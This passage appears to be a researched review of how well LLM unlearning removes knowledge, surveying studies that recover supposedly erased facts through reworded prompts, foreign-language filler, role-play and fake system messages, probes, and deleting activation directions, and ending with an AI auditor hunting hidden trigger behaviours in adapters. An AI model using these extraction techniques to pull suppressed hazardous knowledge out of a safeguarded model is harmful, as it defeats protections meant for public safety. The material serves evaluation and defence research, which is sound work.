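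Some training methods give more reason than others to expect, before any testing, that a capability is gone. With masking, text labelled as biology never changed the weights that remained, so those weights can have learned biology only from text with a different label or none. GRAM gives less assurance, because its shared weights learned from up to half of the sensitive batches. The case for NULLs depends on the theory that sinks learn unique facts before the backbone does, and the evidence for that theory comes largely from the tests themselves. None of these mechanisms is evidence of what a model could or couldn't work out from the knowledge it keeps.

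Also, only people who know how the developer trained the model can use the higher starting odds. An outsider has to trust the developer's account or rely on a log that the developer could have forged. Thudi and colleagues suggest verifiable computing, in which a developer proves that it ran a particular calculation on particular data. A developer could still choose substitute batches and actually train on them, so Thudi and colleagues would also want controls on where the data came from. They expect such checks to cost too much for ordinary users and suggest that a trusted regulator could carry them out instead.

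## What changing the questions and prompts recovers

An outsider who doesn't trust a developer's account of how it trained a model can still check a null result directly by asking the model different questions. If the model fails a standard set of questions but answers them after a small change in wording, it still had the knowledge. In studies published between 2024 and 2026, some null results held up under this check, but many did not. It is often hard to judge how much knowledge was recovered, because most of these studies have no comparison model that was never trained on it.

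### Scores below chance

Doshi and Stickland (2024) reported in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* that simple changes to the questions raised an unlearned model's score by up to 1,750%. They tested models unlearned with RMU and with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on harmless text. They translated the questions, rewrote them as poems or conversations, replaced technical terms, or put filler text in front. In other trials, they first showed the model five worked examples from another subject. For each model, they reported the most effective change.

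The 1,750% is a rise from 1.0% to 17.8% on the WMDP computer security questions when they were in Farsi. Both scores are below the 25% expected from guessing, so ignorance alone can't explain them, but refusing to choose an option can. Doshi and Stickland counted every unanswered question as wrong and had tuned each model until it scored below 20% on the plain questions. A higher score might therefore mean only that the model was answering more of the questions.

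Fortunately, they also reported how often each model was right when it did choose an option. These are the results for Llama 3, a model with eight billion weights:

| Method and subject | Original model | Unlearned, plain questions | Unlearned, best change | Correct when it answered, best change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU, computer security | 46.6% | 1.0% | 17.8% | 46.8% |
| LLMU, biology | 71.0% | 3.0% | 37.4% | 48.6% |
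| RMU, computer security | 46.6% | 6.0% | 16.4% | 27.4% |
| RMU, biology | 71.0% | 10.8% | 21.3% | 30.4% |

The figures imply that the LLMU model answered about 2% of the plain computer security questions and 38% of the Farsi ones. When it answered, it was right about as often as the original model. It may have answered mainly the questions that were easiest for it, but much of the knowledge had clearly survived. The RMU model's scores also rose, but its answers were only slightly better than guesses, so although its computer security score nearly tripled, this is very weak evidence of recovered knowledge.

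### Filler text in Hindi

A year later, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods with similar changes, using the WMDP biology questions. They gave 25% credit for any answer that didn't name one of the four options, so that a model couldn't raise its score just by starting to guess.

Under this rule, seven of the eight methods withstood the changed prompts. The exception was ELM, which had lowered Zephyr's score from 66.5% to about 30%. When Jang and colleagues put unrelated Hindi text before each question, the score rose to 57.3%. The Hindi text contained no biology, so the answers must have come from the model. This is about the clearest evidence a prompt can give that ELM had only suppressed the knowledge.

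It also shows how much a null result can depend on the choice of prompts. No other change had nearly as large an effect on ELM. If Jang and colleagues had left out the Hindi filler, they might have reported that all eight methods withstood the changed prompts.

Of the seven methods that held up, RMU and two others left the model's general ability about the same. TAR, a method designed to resist tampering with the weights, and three others lowered it. A model that has become worse overall may fail a biology question for reasons unrelated to its knowledge of biology.

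Jang and colleagues conclude that answer formatting explains many of the recoveries reported earlier. This fits Doshi and Stickland's results for RMU, but it only partly explains the results for LLMU, which Jang and colleagues did not test. The LLMU model scored low because it failed to choose an option, and this hid knowledge that the model still had.

### Near-perfect scores on TOFU

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft reported a larger recovery in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026). They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on all 200 fictitious authors in TOFU and applied six unlearning methods to it. Four of the methods change the weights by fine-tuning: NPO, RMU, and two variants of NPO, SimNPO and AltPO. AltPO also rewards the model for plausible false answers. The other two methods, SPUL and ICUL, add material to the prompt without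 changing the weights.

Forget quality is TOFU's comparison with the never-trained reference, and a score above 0.05 is a pass. With two authors to forget, NPO and AltPO each scored 0.919, SimNPO 0.999 and RMU 0.765. The two prompt-based methods, SPUL and ICUL, scored 0.266 and 0.405, but fell to 0.001 and 0.006 with 20 authors to forget. Gupta and colleagues interpret this fall as a collapse of the prompt-based methods. Part of it may occur only because the statistical test then uses 400 questions instead of 40, and so can detect smaller differences. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO still scored above 0.94 on the 400 questions, which is a much stronger pass than the same score on 40.

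Gupta and colleagues then tried to make the four fine-tuned models reveal the 40 answers about two authors. They used eight types of prompt, including role-play, appeals to authority, fake system messages, hypothetical scenarios and multiple-choice questions. Another language model wrote the prompts and rewrote those that failed. A separate judge model, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each response from 0 to 1 by how much of the true answer it revealed. They counted any score above 0.2 as a leak.

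| Method | Forget quality | Leaks, direct request | Leaks, multiple choice | Leaks, average of eight types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

For comparison, what Gupta and colleagues call the unprotected base model leaked 87.5% of the time. This is presumably the model after training on all 200 authors but before any unlearning. If so, the four methods prevented few leaks. If it is instead Llama before training on any of the authors, 87.5% would be the test's false-alarm rate, and the other figures would show nothing.

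The results don't show that clever prompts caused the leaks. A direct request, which does little more than ask the question and demand a factual answer, produced more leaks than the average prompt type for three of the four methods. Forget quality is calculated from the probabilities of prepared right and wrong answers, not from what the model writes, so the contrast between 0.999 and 74.7% may come largely from the change of measure. Checking this would require the same judge to score the models' responses to the plain questions.

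Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *REBEL*, whose procedure Gupta and colleagues followed, and they used a stricter judge. Leaks on TOFU rose from under 5% for plain questions to between 8% and 60%, depending on the method. However, the model that wrote the prompts had access to the true answer, and in one printed example the rewritten question mentions Karachi, the home town it was supposed to draw out.

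### What the judge counted as a leak

Gupta and colleagues checked their judge by having one author examine ten responses without seeing its scores. The author and the judge agreed on seven. In one of the other three, the model had to give the occupations of an invented writer's parents, a florist and a game developer. It answered an architect and a journalist, but the judge scored this 0.739, far above the threshold. In another, a correct disclosure scored 0.190 and didn't count. The ten responses were chosen to cover a range of cases and are too few to estimate an error rate.

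The wrong answer about the parents has 11 of the true answer's 14 words, in the same order, which suggests that the judge responds partly to wording. Gupta and colleagues support their use of the judge by citing the high correlation (0.924) between its scores and ROUGE-L, a measure of overlapping words. But a judge that gave high scores to answers with the right wording and the wrong facts would also correlate with ROUGE-L.

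The same problem may have produced the study's one reassuring result. When Gupta and colleagues asked the questions in seven other languages and scored the responses with ROUGE-L, only 2.95% counted as leaks. A correct answer in Arabic would share almost no words with an English reference answer, so unless they translated the responses first, the zero leak rates for Arabic, Hindi and Japanese are weak evidence about what the models had retained.

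ROUGE-L can also miss a plain disclosure in English. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model which language a TOFU author writes in. The original model said she typically writes her books in English to reach a global audience. After NPO, the model said "She mainly writes in English." Its ROUGE-L score fell from 1.00 to 0.20 and the probability it gave to the original sentence fell from 0.98 to 0.06, so both measures indicated successful unlearning. After gradient ascent, another model answered a question by repeating the word "always", which scored zero, the best possible score, on every measure.

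They attribute the paraphrase to what they call the squeezing effect. The probabilities of all possible responses must add up to one, so when training makes one response less likely, others must become more likely. The biggest gains usually go to responses that were already likely, and many of these are paraphrases of the original. To counter this, they penalise the model's own most confident responses along with the original sentence.

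### What a never-trained model would have scored

Even a perfect judge would count lucky guesses as leaks. Gupta and colleagues illustrate the failure of SimNPO with a prompt that made the model say that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. Another of their leaked facts is that he is male. A model that had never seen anything about him could guess both from his name. Other leaks can't plausibly be guesses. After NPO, the model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing. After AltPO, it named the literary prize that Al-Kuwaiti had won. These last two leaks show that some knowledge survived, but an overall leak rate means little without the rate for a model that was never trained on the removed information.

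*Leak@k* provides such a rate for the same benchmark, though with a smaller Llama and a different way of scoring. Its authors drew 200 responses to each question and used a separate model to check whether each response implied the true answer. They then estimated the share of questions for which at least one response in a given number would leak:

| Model | 1 response | 8 responses | 128 responses |
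|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Never-trained reference | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

With 128 tries, a reference model that never learned about the authors answers 62.2% of the questions correctly at least once. Getting at least one correct response to a question is only about 1.4 times as likely from the original model as from the reference, so it is very weak evidence of surviving knowledge. Getting none is not much stronger evidence that the knowledge is gone, since it is about 3.3 times as likely from the reference as from the original.

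The reference changes the interpretation of every other row. NPO's 74.5% is about halfway between the reference and the original, though it would look like an almost complete failure if the target were zero. BLUR-NPO, a variant of NPO, scores slightly below the reference throughout. LoUK, another recent method, scores far below the reference with one response per question and almost level with it with 128, so a tester who takes only one response would greatly overrate LoUK.

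A model trained with RULE, the method proposed in *Leak@k*, scores so low on leakage that it can't be behaving like a model that never learned the facts, because it avoids even answers that such a model would guess. During training, RULE repeatedly samples the model's responses and adds those that leak to the forget set. The model is therefore trained against much the same kind of test that it later passes, which makes the low score weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone.

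A question based on a news article shows how a false alarm can arise. The correct answer is 669, the number of the bus route that will replace route 666 to the Polish town of Hel. Three unlearned models gave this number in at least one of 64 responses, but so did the reference model, which had never seen the article.

Repeated sampling still uncovers knowledge that a single response misses, but how much depends on the settings. Most services let developers set top-p, which limits the model's choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a given total. Leaks on TOFU barely increased with more responses when top-p was 0.2, but rose steeply when it was 1, which allows every token. This happened even at a low temperature, which normally makes responses more predictable. A company that fixes top-p at a low value on its own website may therefore prevent many of these leaks, but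 anyone who has the weights can change the setting.

### Facts reached in several steps

Questions can also test for a forgotten fact indirectly. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, tested six unlearning methods on three models with between 8 and 32 billion weights. They turned single facts into questions with six logical structures. For example, instead of asking which country Louis Joseph was a citizen of, they asked which continent that country is on. Other questions required the model to eliminate alternatives or reason backwards from a false consequence. They measured what share of the original model's accuracy each method had removed.

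The results depended heavily on the structure of the question. On Llama 3.1, NPO removed 72% of the accuracy on direct questions, but only 27% on questions that required backward reasoning and 31% on those that required elimination. RMU removed only 22% on direct questions but 81% on elimination questions. A third method, which shifts the model's attention away from important words, made the model over 50% more accurate than before on questions that apply a general rule to a particular case.

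A tester who asks only direct questions would therefore overrate NPO and underrate RMU. But naming the right continent is weaker evidence than naming the right country, because there are far fewer continents to guess from. Accuracy on multi-step questions can also fall because the model's reasoning is damaged, whether or not it has forgotten the fact. One method that scored very well on forgetting and robustness also halved Llama's score on a general reasoning test. Qian and colleagues used real facts and the Harry Potter novels, so they had no reference model that had never been trained on this material and could separate these explanations.

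A model can infer some facts even if unlearning has truly removed them. For example, one that has lost the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can work it out if it still knows that they have the same parents. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, measured how much of this supporting knowledge survives. They took 100 facts from the Harry Potter novels that each of two recent models (Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B) knew, and mapped the chains of other known facts from which each fact could be inferred. They scored unlearning from 0 (every chain as strong as before) to 1 (every chain broken). They tested the links one at a time and didn't check whether the model could put them together.

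When they used NPO to remove only the target facts, Qwen scored 0.79 and Gemma 0.57. The removal had weakened most of Qwen's chains without targeting them. Qwen's score fell to −0.17 when they instead fine-tuned it by training only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute. The negative score means that the model had, on average, become more confident of the supporting facts.

Removing every supporting fact as well raised Gemma's score to 1.00, but its agreement with the original model on neighbouring facts and its score on a reasoning test both fell to zero. Wang and colleagues therefore look for the set of facts whose removal breaks every known chain with the least damage to the model. Gemma then scored 0.70 and kept 90% agreement on the neighbouring facts, though some chains clearly survived.

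If a model can still infer a removed fact from other facts, that does not necessarily mean that unlearning failed when the standard is a model never trained on the removed fact. A model that had never read that Ron and Ginny are siblings could still infer it from knowing who their parents are.

### The same problem in image generators

Developers also try to erase concepts, such as an artist's style, from models that turn text into pictures. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, showed early on that several such methods left the concept recoverable. These models convert each word of a prompt into a list of numbers. The researchers left the model's weights unchanged and searched for a new list, matching no real word, that made the model draw the erased concept.

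They found the list by fitting it to sample pictures of the concept, so the list itself could have supplied some of the missing information. This makes the result weaker evidence than Jang and colleagues' result with Hindi filler, which contained nothing about the answers.

In *When Are Concepts Erased from Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) extended the search beyond text. Among other tests, they gave the model part of a picture to complete and altered the steps by which it turns random noise into an image. Their results show why resistance to adversarial text does not establish erasure. There are fewer such ways to test a text-only language model, but anyone with its weights can alter the calculation between the prompt and the response.

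### When no prompt works

Some unlearned models fail on every prompt because they hardly answer at all. *Leak@k* reports that a Zephyr model unlearned with NPO stayed at 26% on the WMDP biology questions however many responses the testers drew and whatever settings they used. The model produced gibberish when allowed to write freely, and when given a fifth option for not knowing the answer, it chose that option more than 90% of the time. More prompts of the same kind would be unlikely to reveal any knowledge that remains in such a model.

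RMU is a more informative case. In Jang and colleagues' tests, no change of prompt recovered the hazardous knowledge from the RMU model, which had lost little general ability. The same prompts did recover suppressed knowledge from ELM, so they could detect one kind of suppression. But other researchers had recovered hazardous knowledge from an RMU model by changing its activations.

Failing to recover a capability with many varied prompts is therefore only weak evidence that it is gone from the weights. The result is still useful to a company whose customers can only type prompts, provided the model can answer other questions normally.

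## What looking inside the model can and cannot show

Anyone who has a model's weights can look for knowledge that never reaches the output, for example in the activations from before the layer that scrambles it. The usual tool, a linear probe, can miss knowledge that the model has or appear to find knowledge that it doesn't.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can still tell true statements about viruses from false ones. The tester runs the model on several hundred statements with known answers and records the activations $h$ at one layer, often at the last token. The model's weights stay fixed. The probe turns each list of activations into a probability that the statement is true,

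$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}},$$

and training adjusts the list of numbers $w$ and the constant $b$ until $p$ is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The tester then measures how often the probe is right about statements that played no part in its training.

Since $w\cdot h$ is a weighted sum, the probe can use only information that lies along a single direction in the space of activations. It will miss a fact that the model encodes in a more complicated way, such as in an activation's size regardless of its sign. It will also miss a fact that is present at a different layer or token. With too few training examples, it may fail to find a direction that does exist. Like other null results, a probe that scores at chance therefore doesn't show that the fact is absent.

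False alarms are harder to spot, because the probe is itself a model and can learn things from its own training data. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo can't have learned the random tags, so a probe that predicts them correctly must have memorised which tag goes with each word.

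A linear probe identified 97.2% of the real parts of speech and about 71% of the random tags. A probe with one extra layer of neurons identified 97.3% of the real parts of speech but also about 93% of the random tags, so its high score on parts of speech was much weaker evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's scores on the real and random tags selectivity, and recommend choosing probes with high selectivity.

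For unlearning, a reference model that was never trained on the removed data is an even better control. A probe for people's birthplaces might only learn to guess them from surnames, but it could do that equally well on the reference model, so such guessing would not explain a higher score on the unlearned model.

A probe can also find information that the model has but doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues removed linguistic properties from a model's activations and measured how much worse its predictions became. How well a probe could find a property did not predict how much worse the model did without it. Information that the model never uses may not count as a capability on the behavioural view, but it does on the strict view, because an attacker could retrain the model to use it.

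### Early attempts to erase a concept

Researchers learned how easily these tests mislead before anyone tried to make a large language model unlearn facts. In the late 2010s, many wanted to remove attributes such as gender from a network's activations so that its decisions could not depend on them.

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg (2018) trained networks to predict properties of tweets, such as whether the tone was positive. They also trained a second classifier, called the adversary, to guess the author's race, gender or age from the network's activations, and trained the main network to make the adversary fail. By the end, the adversary's accuracy was close to the 50% expected by chance. They then froze the network and trained a new classifier to guess the same attribute from its activations. The new classifier was right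 about 56% to 63% of the time, depending on the task and attribute.

The recovered signal is weak, but the adversary had given no sign of it. The network had learned to defeat one particular classifier.

In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Goldberg found that more information remained after removal. They studied word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent words. One popular method of removing gender bias subtracts a "gender direction" from words that should be neutral. Afterwards, "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and other words with the same stereotype. When Gonen and Goldberg sorted the most biased words into two clusters, the clusters matched the original bias 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the removal. A non-linear classifier trained on 1,000 such words correctly guessed the original bias of 88.9% of 4,000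 others.

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Abhinav Kumar, Chenhao Tan and Amit Sharma, 2022) explains why using a probe as the target for removal works badly. It proves that a probe is likely to rely partly on features that merely accompany the concept, even when the concept's own features would be enough for perfect accuracy. For example, if most of the virology texts in a training sample are formal and most of the others are chatty, a probe for virology will depend partly on formality. A developer who erases whatever the probe uses will then remove some formality and leave some virology. The paper also shows that, in the worst case, this can destroy everything useful in the activations.

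### What LEACE proves

For linear probes, there is a complete solution. Nora Belrose, David Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) published it as *LEACE*, short for least-squares concept erasure. Let $X$ be the activations at some layer and $Z$ the concept to erase, such as whether a text is about virology. They prove that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of $Z$:

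$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid Z=z]=\mathbb{E}[X]\quad\text{for every } z.$$

"Better" here means a lower average loss, for any convex loss function, including the one normally used to train probes. Half of the proof follows from convexity. A classifier's average loss over the virology texts is at least as large as its loss on their average activation, and the same holds for the other texts. If both groups have the same average activation, the classifier makes the same prediction there for both, and always making that prediction does at least as well as the classifier.

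LEACE achieves this with a formula that needs no training:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}P\,W\,(x-\mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ picks out the directions correlated with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. This adjustment changes the activations least, in average squared distance, of all the linear adjustments that stop every linear classifier from detecting the concept.

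The guarantee covers only linear probes. For example, an activation might be $-1$ or $1$, equally often, when the text is about chemistry, and $-3$ or $3$, equally often, when it is about biology. Both averages are zero, so LEACE leaves the activation unchanged, and a linear probe trained in the usual way learns nothing from it. But the activation's absolute value always identifies the subject. If the two subjects are equally common, even a linear rule that answers "biology" above 2 and "chemistry" otherwise is right 75% of the time. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies to convex losses, because accuracy is not a convex loss. The model's later layers are non-linear, so they could use the information.

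The theorem also covers only one layer at a time and the kind of text that the averages came from. Applying LEACE at layer 10 proves nothing about layer 9, or about virology questions in Hindi if all the samples were in English. After LEACE, a linear probe at the layer where it was applied is bound to fail, so that failure is no evidence about what remains in other forms.

### Probing unlearned language models

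Lynch and colleagues' probe did as well on the model trained to unlearn Harry Potter as on the original. But they did not compare these results with a model that had never been trained on the novels, so they could not tell how much of the score came from the novels and how much from general knowledge or the wording of the questions.

Some methods make such a result inevitable. Two of the methods for image classifiers that Tu and colleagues tried change only the last layer. The activations in earlier layers stay the same, so a probe on any of those layers must give exactly the same score as before unlearning. At the other extreme, RMU scrambles the activations that a probe would read.

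Looking at the weights avoids some of these difficulties. Each neuron has an output vector, a fixed list of numbers. When the neuron fires, it adds a multiple of this vector to the running total of activations that passes up through the layers, and the more strongly it fires, the larger the multiple. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2024) translated such vectors into the words they make more likely. Some vectors corresponded to a recognisable concept, and the researchers collected hundreds of these from two open models. Existing unlearning methods mostly stopped the model from using these vectors and hardly changed the vectors themselves. When the researchers damaged the vectors directly, the model lost the associated knowledge.

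An intact vector is good evidence that some of the stored material survives, because researchers can find it without training a probe. But if unlearning had destroyed the vector, the concept could still be somewhere in the weights that the search missed.

*Erase or Hide?* (2025) offers an explanation of why the stored material survives. It uses an attribution method, which estimates how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of a given answer. Common unlearning methods mostly created or strengthened neurons that lower the probability of the correct answer, rather than weakening the neurons that raise it, as erasing the knowledge should. The paper calls these created or strengthened neurons spurious unlearning neurons. The original neurons stay intact, so the answer can return if later training disrupts the spurious ones. The paper proposes a method, Ssiuu, that penalises this shortcut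 during unlearning. Because Ssiuu trains against the attribution scores, those scores are a poor way to check whether it worked.

*Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which unlearned models still contained hidden knowledge that probing could find. Models that reason in writing before they answer were especially prone to leaving traces of this knowledge in their intermediate steps while leaving it out of the answer.

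The evidence is mixed. Jang and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods with biology questions, trained probes, and examined the logits, the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities. The logits agreed closely with the models' visible answers, and RMU and TAR withstood all three kinds of test. Jang and colleagues concluded that changes in answer format were unlikely to be hiding knowledge in unlearned models. A later study of computer security questions reached almost the opposite conclusion about some of the same methods.

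### Fourteen of 23 models

That study is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, which Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog on 23 November 2026 as part of the company's fellowship programme. They took published models to which developers had applied unlearning, using the computer security part of WMDP, to find out how each family of methods lowers the score and whether the facts remain.

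Shone and Dunlap tested 23 models on the benchmark's 1,987 computer security questions. The usual score depends on which letter, A to D, the model picks. By that measure the unlearning had worked, and some models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. They then removed the letters and compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the four answers. According to Infobae (2026), an Argentine news site, 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct text the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

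To pick a letter, a model has to work out the answer, match it to an option and recall that option's label. Unlearning can break the last two steps without affecting the first. This may partly explain why Jang and colleagues found less. They used different questions, and if the logits they used were for the option letters, damage to the matching step would have lowered both of their scores.

"Most" means more than half, so a model could be among the 14 and still fail many questions that it used to get right. A model without specialist knowledge could also score above 25%, here as on the usual test, because the correct answer to an exam question is often the most natural-sounding one. The questions that the original model got right will also include some that need no specialist knowledge. Even so, the large gap between the two scores shows that the letter test was missing a lot.

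Infobae adds that the study did not measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out an attack. Ranking four prepared answers is much easier than writing working instructions.

### Two ways of hiding an answer

Shone and Dunlap's main contribution is an account of what happens between the question and the wrong answer. They found two mechanisms.

In the first, text on the forbidden topic activates certain neurons whose output is noise that disrupts the calculation of the answer. After unlearning, these neurons fire 20 to 100 times as strongly on computer security text as they did before, but fire little on other text. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. Here the trigger is the whole topic of computer security. The methods that look most successful on the standard test work this way.

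*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) had already predicted something similar without looking at neurons. To explain why retraining a model on some of the removed facts also brings back others, it suggested that unlearning adds an inhibitor that depends on context. If a single inhibitor blocks the whole topic, disabling it for a few facts would release the rest.

In the second mechanism, the model seems to calculate the answer in its middle layers and then suppress it shortly before the output. Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR all seem to work this way. According to *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Ifeng, these methods make some neurons that were already active on every kind of text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, and in TAR hundreds of times as strongly. Because these neurons respond to all text, the damage spreads to harmless text, which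 fits the loss of general ability that Jang and colleagues saw in the TAR model.

The first mechanism raises the question of whether WMDP rewards methods that erase facts. The benchmark gives developers texts to unlearn, then tests the model on questions that need not be about facts in those texts. A method that erased only the facts in the texts would hardly lower the score on questions about other facts, while a method that responds to the topic lowers the score on every question about computer security, including those on facts that never appeared in the unlearning training. Infobae reports that Shone and Dunlap reach a similar conclusion, that a technique that really erased the dangerous information might not do well on today's tests.

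A very low WMDP score may therefore be a reason to suspect a switch, though a method could in principle produce the same score by finding and destroying a model's knowledge of the whole subject. The study gives little sign that current methods do so. Shone and Dunlap doubt that computer security knowledge can be completely removed from a trained model if it was missing from the texts chosen for removal. They suggest separating such knowledge during training instead, as GRAM and gradient masking do.

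### Does restoring neurons put the knowledge back?

To test their account, Shone and Dunlap tried to undo the mechanisms. In several of the unlearned models, they restored only a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and some of the correct answers ranked first again. Restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

One objection is that the restored weights come from the original model, which knew the answers, so the researchers may have put the knowledge back themselves. Although a few dozen neurons are a tiny share of the model, they can hold many facts. An eight-billion-weight Llama has about 460,000 neurons with 12,288 weights each, so forty neurons have nearly half a million weights.

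The comparison with random neurons doesn't rule out this objection, because the result would be the same if unlearning had erased the facts from forty particular neurons. Restoring those forty would bring the facts back, and restoring another forty would not.

Two other findings make the objection less likely to be right. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), switched neurons off until a model got a fact wrong. Ifeng reports that this took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. If a single fact usually depends on more than a few dozen neurons, it is hard to see how so few could hold the answers to a whole range of questions. The neurons involved mostly represented related concepts. When the researchers switched off those that linked *One Hundred Years of Solitude* to Gabriel García Márquez, the model named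 Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. A model that has lost a fact may well make this kind of sensible mistake, whereas many unlearned models produce noise.

The other finding is stronger because it involves removing something from the model. In models unlearned with two methods called K-FADE and CUT, Shone and Dunlap noticed that computer security questions shifted the activations in one common direction. When they deleted only that direction, the share of questions on which the correct answer came first rose from between 32% and 47% to between 72% and 84%.

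Deleting a direction applies the same operation to every question, and the only outside information is the choice of direction. This can't supply the answer to any of the questions, so the hundreds of different answers must have come from the rest of the unlearned model. That is about as close to proof of suppression as an experiment on a finished model can get.

A similar test could settle the doubt about the restored neurons. A researcher could switch them off instead of returning them to their original state. If the answers still came back, the neurons had been blocking them. If not, the researcher could copy the original neurons into a reference model that was never trained on the removed material and see whether the answers appeared. This second test makes sense only if both models started from the same weights, as they do in TOFU, because a neuron copied between unrelated models would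 be meaningless.

### What the other nine models show

In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer came first on most of the questions that the original model got right. In the other nine it did not, but this null result from one test does not show that unlearning worked. The study also contains evidence that the test misses answers a model still has. Before the deletion, the K-FADE and CUT models had the correct answer first less than half of the time. If Shone and Dunlap calculated those shares on the same set of questions, these models were among the nine, and a single deletion then revealed that most of the answers were still there.

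Some of the other models may really have lost knowledge. Or they may have lost so much general ability that they can't rank any answers sensibly, or have a disruption that takes more than one direction to remove. A tester can't distinguish these possibilities with computer security questions alone, but could first check how well the model ranks answers to harmless questions of similar difficulty, then compare the model with a reference on the security questions.

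The answers that didn't return in the K-FADE and CUT models are just as ambiguous. After the deletion, the models still ranked a wrong answer first on between 16% and 28% of the questions. Almost any fine-tuning changes some answers, so a control model with the same amount of training on unrelated text would show how many changes to expect. Only failures beyond that number would need another explanation, which could be another form of suppression.

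Inc. Russia (2026), a business magazine's website, points out that the recovery in the study was partial and that the results apply to particular methods and models, so they don't show that complete removal is impossible.

### Removing a direction from RMU models

The best-known recovery of this kind is in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* (2024), by Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai. RMU trains a model to push its activations on hazardous text towards a single random point. Arditi and Chughtai removed the direction towards that point, and the model mostly stopped producing gibberish about hazardous subjects and regained a large part of its knowledge, but not all of it.

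They suggested that RMU has two effects. A shallow one fills the activations with junk, which removing the direction clears away. A deeper one keeps some of the knowledge out of reach even after that. The first claim is as strong as the K-FADE and CUT result, since the researchers only removed a direction. The second is based on a null result, so the remaining knowledge might be gone, or it might be recoverable through a change they didn't try.

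This also explains why probes did so badly on RMU models. A probe has to find a faint signal about the correct answer in activations that are mostly junk. Anyone who relied on Li and colleagues' probes would have greatly underestimated how much knowledge was left.

A more recent paper, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* (2026), removed a different direction from unlearned versions of a Llama model and recovered none of the lost score on the WMDP biology questions. The original model had scored 73.2%. Arditi and others had found earlier that this direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request, so removing it should have restored the score if unlearning had merely taught the model to refuse.

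The two results are compatible. A model that has learned to produce junk is not refusing, so it still produces junk after its ability to refuse is removed. The failed recovery is good evidence that ordinary refusals were not hiding the knowledge, but very weak evidence that the knowledge was gone. If the same experimenter had tried only the refusal direction on an RMU model, the result would have seemed to support the claim that the knowledge had been removed, even though Arditi and Chughtai had shown that much of it can be recovered using another direction.

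Knowing where to look inside a model makes supposedly removed knowledge much easier to find. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* examines LUNAR, a method that redirects a model's activations on forgotten topics so that it responds that it doesn't know. A comparison of the weights before and after unlearning showed that the change lay almost entirely along one direction. Removing that direction restored every answer in the forget set of PISTOL, a benchmark of invented contracts. Because the contracts are invented, lucky guesses can't explain the recovery.

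That comparison required the original weights, and anyone who has those has no need to attack the unlearned copy. The result is therefore unimportant as a threat but very useful as a test, because a developer always has both versions. A developer who compares them can find a simple switch much more reliably than an outsider can, and should be expected to find it.

### How often inspection finds what is there

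The studies so far show that looking inside a model can reveal knowledge that questioning it misses, but they don't show how often looking inside misses such knowledge too. Another part of Shone and Dunlap's work gives a rough idea of how often this happens, though for a different task.

They collected 68 small sets of added weights, called adapters, each of which changes how a model behaves. Of these, 58 gave it a hidden behaviour and 10 were harmless controls. Some of the hidden behaviours hardly ever show in the output. One model gave hints about a secret word but never said it, and another brought up Israeli food only if the year was 2027. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 acted as auditor without being told what each adapter did, and examined each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools. Ifeng reports these success rates:

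| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviours correctly identified |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model along the directions that fine-tuning changed most | 61% |
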